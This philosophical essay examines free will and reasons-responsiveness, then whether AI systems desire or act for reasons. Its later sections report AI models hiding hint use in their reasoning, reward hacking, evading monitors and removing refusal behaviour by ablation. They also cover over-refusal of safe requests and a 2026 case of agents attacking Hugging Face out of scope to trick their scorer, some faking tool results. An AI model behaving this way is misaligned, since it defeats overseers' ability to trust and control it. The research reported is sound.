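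This difference is real, and it would show in their other behavior. The unwilling addict would welcome a pill that removed his craving, whereas the wanton would have no particular use for one. But a critic who thinks that choosing is only responding will say that the unwilling addict just has more dispositions, and an objection from Watson strengthens the critic's case. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so including it in the conflict adds a contender without giving any of them special authority. A man could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins. Adding a third-order desire to settle this would raise the same problem again.

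Frankfurt saw the threat of a regress and replied that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about whether he wants to want it. Watson thinks that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or relies on the commitment itself, in which case higher-order desires aren't needed. People usually commit themselves to *doing* things, after all. They ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to be moved by.

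Watson himself proposes that people value some things as well as wanting them. A woman brought up to think that divorce is wicked may shrink from it even though she sees no justification for staying in her marriage. She wants to avoid divorce, but this desire doesn't express what she values. According to Watson, a compulsive thief is unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement about what is worth doing, not because something caused the desire. Watson adds that the desire might even arise at random.

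This fits the man who distrusts his hunger because his steroids are causing it. He first judges that he doesn't need food, and if he then wants his hunger to lose, it is because of that judgement. The case also suggests how discrediting a desire differs from outweighing it. A rival craving would oppose the hunger with a force of the same kind, but in judging that he doesn't need food, the man denies that his hunger is a reason to eat, however strong it is.

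Watson admits that valuing something consists partly of being disposed to want it and to try to get it. So he has given a reason to think that people who choose respond to what they judge worthwhile, which may not be what they most strongly desire, but he hasn't shown that choosing isn't responding.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Fischer and Ravizza start from the kind of control that Jones has, which Fischer illustrates with a car. A driver steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, a fault in the steering would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn left. He couldn't have made the car go left, but he did guide it to the right, which he wouldn't have done if he had sneezed and jerked the wheel. Fischer calls this *guidance control*. A driver whose steering works normally also has *regulative control*, because he could have guided the car somewhere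 else.

Fischer thinks that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a "mechanism" that is the person's own and is suitably responsive to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean the way the action comes about. Jones's mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning. If Black had intervened, a different mechanism would have operated. So to find out how responsive Jones is, we leave Black out and ask what Jones would have done if he had reasoned normally about different reasons.

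Nobody responds perfectly to reasons, and a theory that demanded it would excuse every weak-willed person. But it isn't enough to respond to just one reason. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets that low standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis, a difficulty that Fischer and Ravizza call "the problem of strange patterns". In their book *Responsibility and Control*, they therefore require more of a person's recognition of reasons than of her reaction to them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the resulting definition precisely. In slightly simpler terms, a mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive* if and only if it meets two conditions:

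- **Receptivity:** when that mechanism operates, the person would recognise sufficient reasons to act differently in a range of possible situations that form an understandable pattern. Some of these reasons must be moral ones.
- **Reactivity:** there is at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, she recognises a sufficient reason to act differently, and she acts differently for that reason.

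Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have recognised that $5 million was too much. If she wouldn't have recognised that $6 million was also too much, her judgements about prices make no sense, and the mechanism isn't regularly receptive. One case in which she refused to pay too much would be enough for reactivity.

Fischer and Ravizza defend this lower standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, they say, it can react to all of them. We can test this claim with an example that *Rational Capacities* (Smith 2009) takes from Watson, in which a woman takes a drink she ought to refuse because it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. Suppose three women each have another glass of wine in front of them, and each recognises what she has most reason to do. One is compulsive, one is weak-willed and one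 is self-controlled.

| Situation | Compulsive | Weak-willed | Self-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has nothing to do tomorrow | Drinks it | Drinks it | Drinks it |
| She has to give evidence in court in the morning | Drinks it | Drinks it | Leaves it |
| She has to give evidence, and a friend quietly reminds her | Drinks it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| She learns that someone has poisoned the wine | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

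On the night before the trial, the compulsive woman and the weak-willed woman both drink the wine, and each knows that she shouldn't. They differ in what they would have done if the situation had been slightly different. A reckless woman would also have drunk the wine, but she would have done so because she failed to recognize that the trial was a good enough reason to stop.

The poisoned wine case is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza. The compulsive woman recognises that the poison is a reason to leave the wine, and she leaves it. If someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason, then she could also have reacted to the trial. Yet real compulsion, if there is any, is probably like hers. In a passage that Watson quotes, A. J. Ayer says that a kleptomaniac would steal no matter what he resolved to do, but many real kleptomaniacs would presumably leave the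 goods alone if a policeman were watching.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that terror of the poison activates a different mechanism. But then we need a way to tell when a mechanism has changed, and Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases. According to Todd and Tognazzini, many commentators have criticised the claim that "reactivity is all of a piece", and Fischer has since argued that the core of the theory could survive without it.

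Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns recognition. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. If the pattern of what he recognises is regular enough, the theory counts him as responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't recognise the reason not to. If it isn't regular enough, the theory implies that he wouldn't be responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, either, although he knows that her pain counts. One remedy they consider is to require that he be able to recognise the reason that actually applied. This seems right, and it shows that we can't judge how much control a person had on a given occasion from her general sensitivity to reasons alone.

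The same difficulty affects Smith's distinction between weakness and compulsion. Smith says the weak-willed woman has a capacity for self-control and fails to exercise it, while the compulsive woman lacks the capacity. But why didn't the weak-willed woman exercise it? If she decided the wine was worth the risk, she was reckless. If she tried as hard as she could to stop and failed, it isn't clear why we should think she had the capacity.

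Smith answers that she would have stopped in a whole range of similar situations because of what she is like. In one of them, her friend quietly reminds her. This is good evidence that she has a general capacity for self-control. But a sceptic could say that the reminder would have given her something she needed, and that without it she was as helpless that night as the compulsive woman. The table doesn't settle this, because it records what she would have done in other situations, and the sceptic is asking whether she could have stopped in this one.

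### Whether the ability to choose is a bundle of dispositions

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if earlier events have settled that nothing will ever strike it. If the ability to choose otherwise is a disposition, or a bundle of dispositions, people may likewise have it even if earlier events have settled that they will never use it. This is the main attraction of the view, which Vihvelin, Fara and Smith defend in different versions.

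Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* discusses Vihvelin's version. Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities from wide ones. Someone with the *narrow ability* to play the guitar has the skill and is in a physical and mental state to use it, so a guitarist loses the narrow ability while she is sound asleep. To have the *wide ability*, she also needs a guitar and nobody ready to stop her from picking it up. Vihvelin holds that free will consists in having certain narrow abilities in suitable surroundings.

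Her definition of a narrow ability adapts Lewis's treatment of the electrical wire that goes dead as soon as a conductor touches it. For the abilities it covers, it says roughly this:

> S has the narrow ability to do A if and only if S has some intrinsic property B such that, in a suitable proportion of test cases in which S tried to do A and kept B for long enough, S's trying and S's having B would together cause S to do A.

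Test cases are situations in which S has an opportunity to do A and nothing outside her interferes. Vihvelin requires success in only a suitable proportion of them because even a good guitarist sometimes plays a wrong note. She includes the clause about keeping B because a person, like the wire, might lose an ability at the moment she tried to use it.

Clarke argues that this clause has odd results. The main nerves to Sam's right shoulder are still connected, but so loosely that they would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. If they stayed connected while he tried, his arm would go up, so the definition seems to imply that he is able to raise it. By the same reasoning, a soft-boiled egg is disposed to bounce, because it would bounce if someone dropped it and it kept its shape. The clause excludes the effect of an outside device in the wire case, but in Sam's case it excludes the very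 defect that makes us doubt that he can raise his arm.

Trying also differs from an ordinary stimulus. A vase can be disposed to break when struck without being disposed to get itself struck. But a medieval knight, however clever and agile, isn't able to look for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so can't intend to look for one. At least some abilities therefore seem to require a power to try, and we can't treat trying as something that merely happens to a person from outside.

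Clarke's most damaging point is that the definition leaves out abilities to decide. A woman who decides to accept an invitation doesn't usually try to decide to accept it first. Sometimes she intends to make up her mind there and then, and this intention might count as the stimulus, but people often decide without such an intention. So a theory meant to explain how people can choose otherwise may explain only how they can carry out a choice they have already made.

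Vihvelin could add dispositions with a different stimulus, such as a disposition to decide on something when one sees good enough reasons for it. Clarke suggests that any bundle that amounts to free will should include dispositions to treat certain facts as reasons and to become motivated by them. But then trying would no longer be the important stimulus, and her account would become much more like Fischer and Ravizza's.

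Even this may not satisfy someone who thinks that free will is incompatible with determinism. Clarke points out that such a person can accept that people have skills and opportunities they don't use, since people can obviously be awake and have a working guitar even if determinism is true. The incompatibilist can still say that it is never *up to* them which of their abilities they exercise. Showing that the woman at dinner was disposed to wink, and disposed to keep a straight face when she saw reason to, doesn't show that it was up to her which she did. To show that, we need either an account of "up to her" in terms of dispositions or an argument that there is nothing more to explain.

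### Timing decisions in the laboratory

Many people thought that an experiment published in 1983 by the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues showed that the brain starts an action before the person has chosen anything. If so, a choice can hardly be a special way of responding to reasons.

Five volunteers watched a spot travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly in one movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. When the volunteers said they hadn't planned their movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds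 before the muscle became active. The wish to move, as they reported it, came only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

Libet concluded that the brain begins such acts unconsciously, but thought that people might still have time to veto them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese gave some support to the order of events he reported, but found that few studies had measured the crucial interval. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they were aware of deciding. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That suggests an early leaning towards one button rather than a decision already made.

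Libet's interpretation assumes that when the readiness potential begins, the brain has started to prepare a particular movement. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged this in 2012 with a model in which brain activity drifts up and down until it happens to cross a threshold, and the movement follows. At each small step of time, the activity *x* changes by

> Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

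Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, from the instruction to move at some point. The term *kx* makes the activity leak away as it builds up, *ξ* is a random number, *c* sets the size of the random fluctuations, and *Δt* is the length of the time step. The push alone isn't enough to bring the activity to the threshold, so the exact moment of movement depends largely on chance.

Imagine averaging a river's level over the week before each flood. The average will rise towards the flood, even if nobody could have predicted the flood at the start of the week, because we have picked only the weeks that ended in one. The readiness potential could likewise result from averaging backwards from movements. If so, the brain may not commit to moving until the threshold is reached, much closer to when Libet's volunteers reported wanting to move.

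If activity fluctuates as the model describes, people should respond fastest to a signal when their activity already happens to be near the threshold. The researchers tested this by playing a click at a random time while people were waiting to move spontaneously, and asking them to move as soon as they heard it. As predicted, a slow build-up came before the clicks to which people responded fastest, although no one could have been preparing for a click at that moment. The model may still be wrong, since other processes could produce the same pattern, but it removes the need to suppose that the brain decided half a second early.

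Whichever interpretation is right, Libet's instructions ensured that his volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than the next. Their reasons concerned whether to take part and do as the experimenter asked, which they had decided before the recording began. Leaving the exact moment to random fluctuations would be a sensible way to carry out that decision.

In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared choices of this kind with choices that mattered. They showed 18 people pairs of charities and asked them to choose one from each pair by pressing a key. In some trials, the chosen charity might receive a donation of $1,000 and the other would get nothing. In others, both might receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. The researchers could explain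 this with a model in which random fluctuations settle the arbitrary choices, while the person's view of the charities drives the others.

This is good evidence against assuming that whatever happened in Libet's experiment also happens when people choose for reasons. But it comes from a small group, and the absence of one electrical signal doesn't show that nothing in the brain preceded the decision. Something presumably did, because if the brain compares two charities, we should expect activity in it before the comparison is finished. To threaten the idea of choosing for reasons, evidence would have to show that the outcome is fixed before the person takes account of the reasons.

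We could look for such evidence by giving people a new reason late in the process and seeing whether they respond to it. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues did something similar in 2016. Volunteers could press a pedal whenever they liked while a computer monitored them for signs of a readiness potential. When it detected one, it turned on a red light as a signal not to press. The volunteers could usually hold back if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have started to move, so the readiness potential had not committed them to moving. It is less clear whether they *chose* to hold back, since people may stop at a red light without considering whether to.

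## Applying the distinction to artificial agents

A robot vacuum cleaner is disposed to drive back to its charger when its battery runs low. This disposition isn't automatic in our sense, because we defined automatic dispositions as belonging to living things. The definitions of desire-triggered and rational dispositions don't mention life, so they leave open whether the vacuum cleaner, or a much more capable machine, could do something because it wants to or because it takes itself to have a reason. If a machine could want something without being alive, some desire-triggered dispositions would belong to things that aren't alive, which is one more reason not to treat the kinds as nested.

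### Wanting without being alive

One argument that only living things can want anything starts from their need to keep themselves alive. A mouse that stops eating soon dies, so things can go well or badly for it, and its desires mostly direct it towards what it needs. A vacuum cleaner, by contrast, is not harmed by sitting in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery. Hans Jonas made living things' need to sustain themselves central to his philosophy of biology in the 1960s.

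In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply similar requirements to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text to predict how a text will continue. They hold that an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. Writing an answer does nothing to build or maintain the language model that writes it. The model's goals come from its training and its users, and it ordinarily does nothing until someone sends it text.

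*Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, makes the related suggestion that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, seems to have no simpler desires underlying its pursuit of victory, and so has no "skin in the game". A machine might one day meet this requirement, because it concerns caring rather than being alive.

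Functionalists give the opposite answer. They think a state is a desire because of what it does, such as combining with beliefs to produce action, regardless of what it is made of or whether its owner is alive. They can point out that people want many things that have nothing to do with survival. Milligan's man wants his friend to be right about a distant planet, and a hunger striker wants something more than she wants to live. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that hunger isn't a desire, because desires differ sharply from basic drives. If he is right, a machine could lack such drives and still have desires.

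A defender of the argument from life could reply that nothing would matter to the hunger striker if she hadn't started out as a creature with needs. This may be a good account of where desires come from. But to prove that only a creature that started out with needs can have desires, we would have to show that desires couldn't come from anywhere else.

A robot that gathered its own fuel, replaced its worn parts and fell apart if it stopped would have much of what the mouse has. Anyone who accepts that this robot could want fuel, though it isn't alive, thinks self-maintenance is what matters. But self-maintenance isn't enough for desire, since a paramecium maintains itself and probably wants nothing. Life seems to be a better explanation of why creatures with desires exist than of what desires are.

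Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise a separate objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They deny that current systems are genuine agents, because these systems operate within rigid boundaries set by their pre-programmed objectives. Getting a goal from elsewhere can't be enough to rule out agency, since people got their hunger from natural selection and many of their other wants from their parents. The rigidity of the objectives is a stronger reason for doubt. A person can lose interest in what her parents taught her to want, and a system that could never revise its objectives would differ from her in an important way.

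### Stored values and plans

To test whether rats act on desire, psychologists spoiled a food the rats had learned to work for, and found evidence that they do. We can apply the same test to a machine trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and changes so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often.

Suppose a system can pull either of two levers. The left lever earns a reward of 1 and the right lever 0.5. After the system has learned this, the reward for the left lever drops to 0.

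One way to build the system is to store a single number for each lever, its *action value*, and have the system pull whichever lever has the higher number. After each pull, it moves the number a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

> new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

By the end of training, the stored values are close to 1 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right. When the reward drops, they stay the same until the system pulls the left lever and gets nothing. Each such pull multiplies the left lever's value by 0.9, so it is about 0.53 after six pulls and about 0.48 after seven, which is lower than the right lever's value. If the engineers have switched learning off, the system will keep pulling the left lever for ever.

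The other way is to store what each lever produces and, separately, what each product is worth. Such a system might record that the left lever produces a red token and the right lever a blue one, and that red is worth 1 and blue 0.5. It plans by predicting the result of each pull. Once someone tells it that red tokens are now worth nothing, it calculates that the left lever is worth 0 and the right lever 0.5.

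| | System with stored values | System that plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After training | Left 1, right 0.5: pulls left | Left 1, right 0.5: pulls left |
| Just after the change | Left 1, right 0.5: pulls left | Left 0, right 0.5: pulls right |
| After seven unrewarded pulls of the left lever | Left 0.48, right 0.5: pulls right | Never makes these pulls |

The planner behaves like the rats that pressed the lever less once they had come to dislike the food, while the other system is like the rats that kept pressing after a lot of practice. The planner's choice depends on what the lever leads to, so we can't explain it as just a response that past rewards have strengthened.

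However, a programmer could write this planner in a few lines of code, and hardly anyone would say that it wants red tokens. We have other reasons to think that the rats want the food. They eat it eagerly, search for it and turn away from it once it has made them ill. So we can use the test to decide which of two explanations of a choice is better when we already have reason to think that the chooser wants things, but the test alone doesn't give us that reason.

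Failing the test doesn't prove a lack of desire either. The planner would keep pulling the left lever if nobody told it about the tokens, just as a full rat keeps pressing until it has tasted the pellets while full. Someone could also say that the system with stored values wants reward in general, since its pulls eventually adjust to the rewards.

An immediate switch isn't conclusive evidence of planning. A designer could give the system two lists of stored values, one for when red tokens are worth something and one for when they aren't, and have it look up the right list after each announcement. We could tell such a system from a planner by announcing a combination of values that wasn't used in training. A planner would work out what to do, but the other system would have no list for that combination.

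Butlin thinks both designs can produce agents of some kind. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers that somebody supplies, such as labels for photographs. Only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the *instrumental value* of outputs, meaning how far they help to bring about a goal, and he concludes that it alone gives rise to agents. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

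On this view, the planner pulls the right lever *because* the left one now leads to something worthless. That is a kind of reason, but the planner can't consider whether red tokens are worth having. Reid would say that it lacks judgement about ends, however good its judgement about means. How the planner is classified depends on the phrase "what it takes to be reasons", whose unclear meaning also caused problems in the case of Hunter's cat.

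### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition. It would be no bigger if the pipe were wider, so it does nothing *in order to* block the pipe.

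Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability *p* of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability *q* of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

> pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

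If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.3. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the chances are reversed, and we expect the mouse to start trying to go left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It should also start trying to go left if we keep the original *q* and change *p* to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. If its choices follow both changes, they depend on how its movements lead to cheese, and aren't just a fixed preference for one side.

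The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will go the wrong way, but it is no less of an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing what happens on one occasion from changing the rule that governs every occasion. They use experiments that change the rule to work out which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

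A thermostat isn't an agent under the definition, because it would keep switching the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the policy it produces generally doesn't once the engineers have frozen it.

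They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness, but it may count too many things as agents. Seedlings would have evolved differently if light had come from below, so if we include the process that created a thing, a seedling and the natural selection that shaped it would also make up an agent, even though the seedling doesn't want light.

Language models are harder to classify. Engineers usually leave a model's *weights*, its internal settings, unchanged while people use it, so it looks like a frozen policy. But if someone describes the mouse's situation to a capable model and adds that the cheese has moved, the model will recommend the other direction. We could call this adapting, or say that the model has one fixed policy that takes the description into account. We could also describe a person's lifetime of learning as one fixed rule for turning experiences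 into actions, so the second description doesn't by itself disqualify the model.

Later work examines how goal-directed a language model is, and not just whether it counts as an agent. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and that failure would not be evidence about its goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has. For example, a model might estimate lengths carefully when that is its only task, but make one careless estimate when it needs the length for a larger project. Across four main tasks, most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

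Those models are now old, and an agent can score low and still want something. A student who badly wants to pass may still not check his sums. But the measure avoids confusing inability with indifference, a problem that also arose for Larry and his red sweets.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested how changes to an agent's surroundings affected its behaviour. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected what it did. The researchers also used *probes*, small programs for detecting information about the goal in the model's internal activity. Information that a probe finds is present in the model, but the model might not be using it. To show that the information guides the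 agent, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the agent then headed somewhere else.

### Goals that may not be desires

A language model becomes a *language agent* when programmers add software that lets it act over time. The software may include a memory, a list of goals, and a loop that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action. In the best-known example, from 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a town with 25 characters. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

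Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, compares their argument with Butlin's "The agency in language agents". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that language agents qualify on almost all the leading theories of belief and desire, including theories that identify them with dispositions. They exclude anything whose every movement we can explain by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. This rules out a puppet, which raises its arm because the puppeteer means it to. It doesn't rule out language agents, because nobody at the software company meant, for example, a character to invite a particular neighbour.

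Butlin accepts that the characters are agents, though he regards a basic chatbot as a borderline case. According to the slides, he requires an agent to be able to produce outputs that we can explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value, and the characters' memories and reflections let them learn which actions serve their goals. But he doesn't think that representing a goal is enough for desiring it.

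He relies partly on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. Radioman sees nothing good about radios being on, and the state has no connection with anything else he cares about. Butlin proposes two further conditions for a desire:

- The system must select its actions by a process whose job is to find actions that serve its objectives. It is an open question whether a language model does this or only continues text in the way that an agent would.
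- The system must acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, these include frustration, which can lead them to give up desires that conflict.

Park's characters fail the second condition, because designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

Radioman may not show what Butlin needs. We could say that he wants to turn on radios but that this want gives him no reason to do it. Larry's aversion to red sweets similarly seems genuine, even though it fits badly with his other concerns and he would be glad to lose it. Butlin can reply that Larry acquired most of his wants through the normal process, so one persistent exception doesn't matter, whereas Park's characters have no such process. This reply makes the second condition more plausible as a test of whether a creature has desires at all than as a test of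 each desire.

Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI", listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople, considers arguments on both sides and suggests that artificial systems can also help us evaluate proposed conditions for desire. These systems can separate features that always occur together in animals. A rat that plans also gets hungry, feels frustrated and learns from pleasure, so experiments on rats don't show which of these its wanting depends on.

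In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) describes a system's agency by a profile with several dimensions, including how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, and whether it can plan far ahead and act for reasons. A chess program would score high on planning and low on its effect on the world, and a cat roughly the reverse. Such a profile describes the differences between machines better than a yes or no would. But someone who knew the whole profile could still wonder whether the machine wanted anything, unless wanting consists in scoring high enough on some dimension.

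*Position* (2025) is more sceptical about language agents. It describes them as *stateless* even with added memory and tools, because the underlying model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Their outputs are also partly random and sensitive to how people phrase things, and they deal with the world only through language. These features make it doubtful that there is a single, lasting, consistent agent. The lack of memory seems less of a problem for brief wants than for long projects. A man with severe amnesia can want a glass of water, but he may need a written reminder that he wanted to write a novel.

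### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write out some reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This seems to offer evidence that we lack for cats, a statement of the reasons. On Schroeder's account, a person's reason is what he could sincerely give if someone asked. But a model might write down good reasons that had nothing to do with its answer, just as the woman on the bus might say she stood up because of the man's stick when she was really getting off.

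Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

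In another experiment, researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model said yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. Arcuschin's team judged that GPT-4o-mini rationalised in this way in 13 per cent of pairs, and that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did so in 0.04 per cent.

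These findings differ in what they show about acting for reasons. A professor's opinion is a fairly good reason to choose an answer, so a model that follows it without saying so may still be responding to a reason. A leaning towards the word "yes", however, is no reason to think that X is bigger than Y. When that leaning settles the answer and the model argues for it afterwards, the model did not choose its answer for the reasons it gives.

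People also fail to report what influenced their choices. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why they had chosen it, none of them mentioned its position. We don't conclude from this that those shoppers never act for reasons, and unreported hints alone shouldn't lead us to conclude it about the models.

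Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in 2025 by giving models tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. The text then tended to reveal what the models were doing, and the models struggled to hide it from a monitor without considerable help. Similarly, someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper shows how she got the result, but her explanation of why she likes a painting may be a guess. Newer models have replaced the ones used in all these studies, so the percentages may be out of date, but changing one influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it is still a good method.

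Outside a laboratory, investigators usually have only records of what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR tried to establish why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the program that would score them.

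METR, which evaluates AI systems, had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. These analysts could attribute several motives to each agent. They found an interest in the scoring program in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When they had to name one main motive, they chose understanding the scoring program for about 60 per cent of the agents.

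METR warns that its staff had no time to check these classifications carefully. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models the attacking agents ran on, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed also contained tool commands or results that the agents had faked, though METR found only small and obvious tests of such faking.

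Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting the written reasons. One leading agent had hoped that Hugging Face's computers would give it access to the software it was supposed to break into. After others looked and found no connection between the two, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if that hope was motivating it, much as a cat that wants a bird stops stalking when the bird flies away. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

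Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Somebody could test whether these considerations made a difference by putting the same model in the same position with an achievable task, or without other agents. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the model responsible for most of the attack.

### Chance and refusal

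A language model given the same request ten times may agree eight times and refuse twice. This can look like a two-way power, since the model has everything it needs to agree but sometimes refuses.

The variation comes from a simple step at the end. The model gives a score to each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random, favouring higher scores. A setting called the *temperature*, *T*, controls how strongly it favours them. If there are only two options, with scores *a* for agreeing and *r* for refusing, then

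> chance of agreeing ÷ chance of refusing = e^((a − r)/T)

Suppose that *a* is greater than *r* by 1.39. At a temperature of 1, the model is four times as likely to agree as to refuse, so it refuses 20 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it refuses about 6 per cent of the time, and at 2 about 33 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, so does the refusal rate.

An engineer can therefore change how often the model refuses without changing the request or anything the model has learned. Nothing about the request explains why the third run ended in a refusal and the fourth didn't. The refusal is more like the decay of a radium atom than like the woman at dinner not winking, since she had a reason not to. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and a random draw isn't up to the model. It is also hard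 to find anything in the draw that counts as the model settling what it does, in Steward's sense.

If information that a request is dangerous raised a model's chance of refusing from 20 to 99 per cent, the model would be responding to a reason not to agree. Software that always picked the option with the highest score could respond in this way too. So we should look for the power to refrain in what changes the scores, and randomness neither helps nor prevents that power.

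Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal may be a learned reaction to certain words. Suppose a model refuses to say how many painkillers would kill someone. We could rephrase the question without the word "kill", leaving the danger the same, and see whether the model still refuses. We could also keep the word and remove the danger, as Paul Röttger and colleagues did in XSTest. It includes 250 safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Some models refused many of the safe requests.

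A weighed refusal should also change when the balance of reasons changes. If the user adds that her child has just swallowed some of the tablets, the model should tell her to call for emergency help and give her whatever information she needs. It should also adjust its response to important facts that nobody anticipated during training. A model that only reacted to familiar wording would have no basis for treating those facts as important.

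A trained disposition can involve weighing reasons. The honest woman's parents trained her to be honest, and she may still consider each time whether the truth would do harm. Developers can likewise train a model to write out the relevant rules and apply them before it answers. We would then have to check, as Chen and colleagues did with hints, whether the written weighing affects the answer.

Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in each of 13 language models depended on a single direction, a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Whether refusal is automatic or rational depends on what activates this pattern, just as a knee jerk and a deliberate kick share motor neurons but have different causes. The pattern could be activated by a word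 or by a comparison of the harm with the benefit.

### Responsibility and moral status

People ask what kind of agent a machine is partly to learn whether to blame it and partly to learn whether they could wrong it. The classification bears on these two questions differently.

| If the system | Responsibility | Moral status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither wants anything nor acts for reasons | It has none. People answer for what it does. | Its agency gives it none, though it would matter morally if it could suffer. |
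| acts on desires without weighing whether to | It isn't to blame, any more than a hungry dog is. | It may have some, if frustrating a desire is enough to harm someone. |
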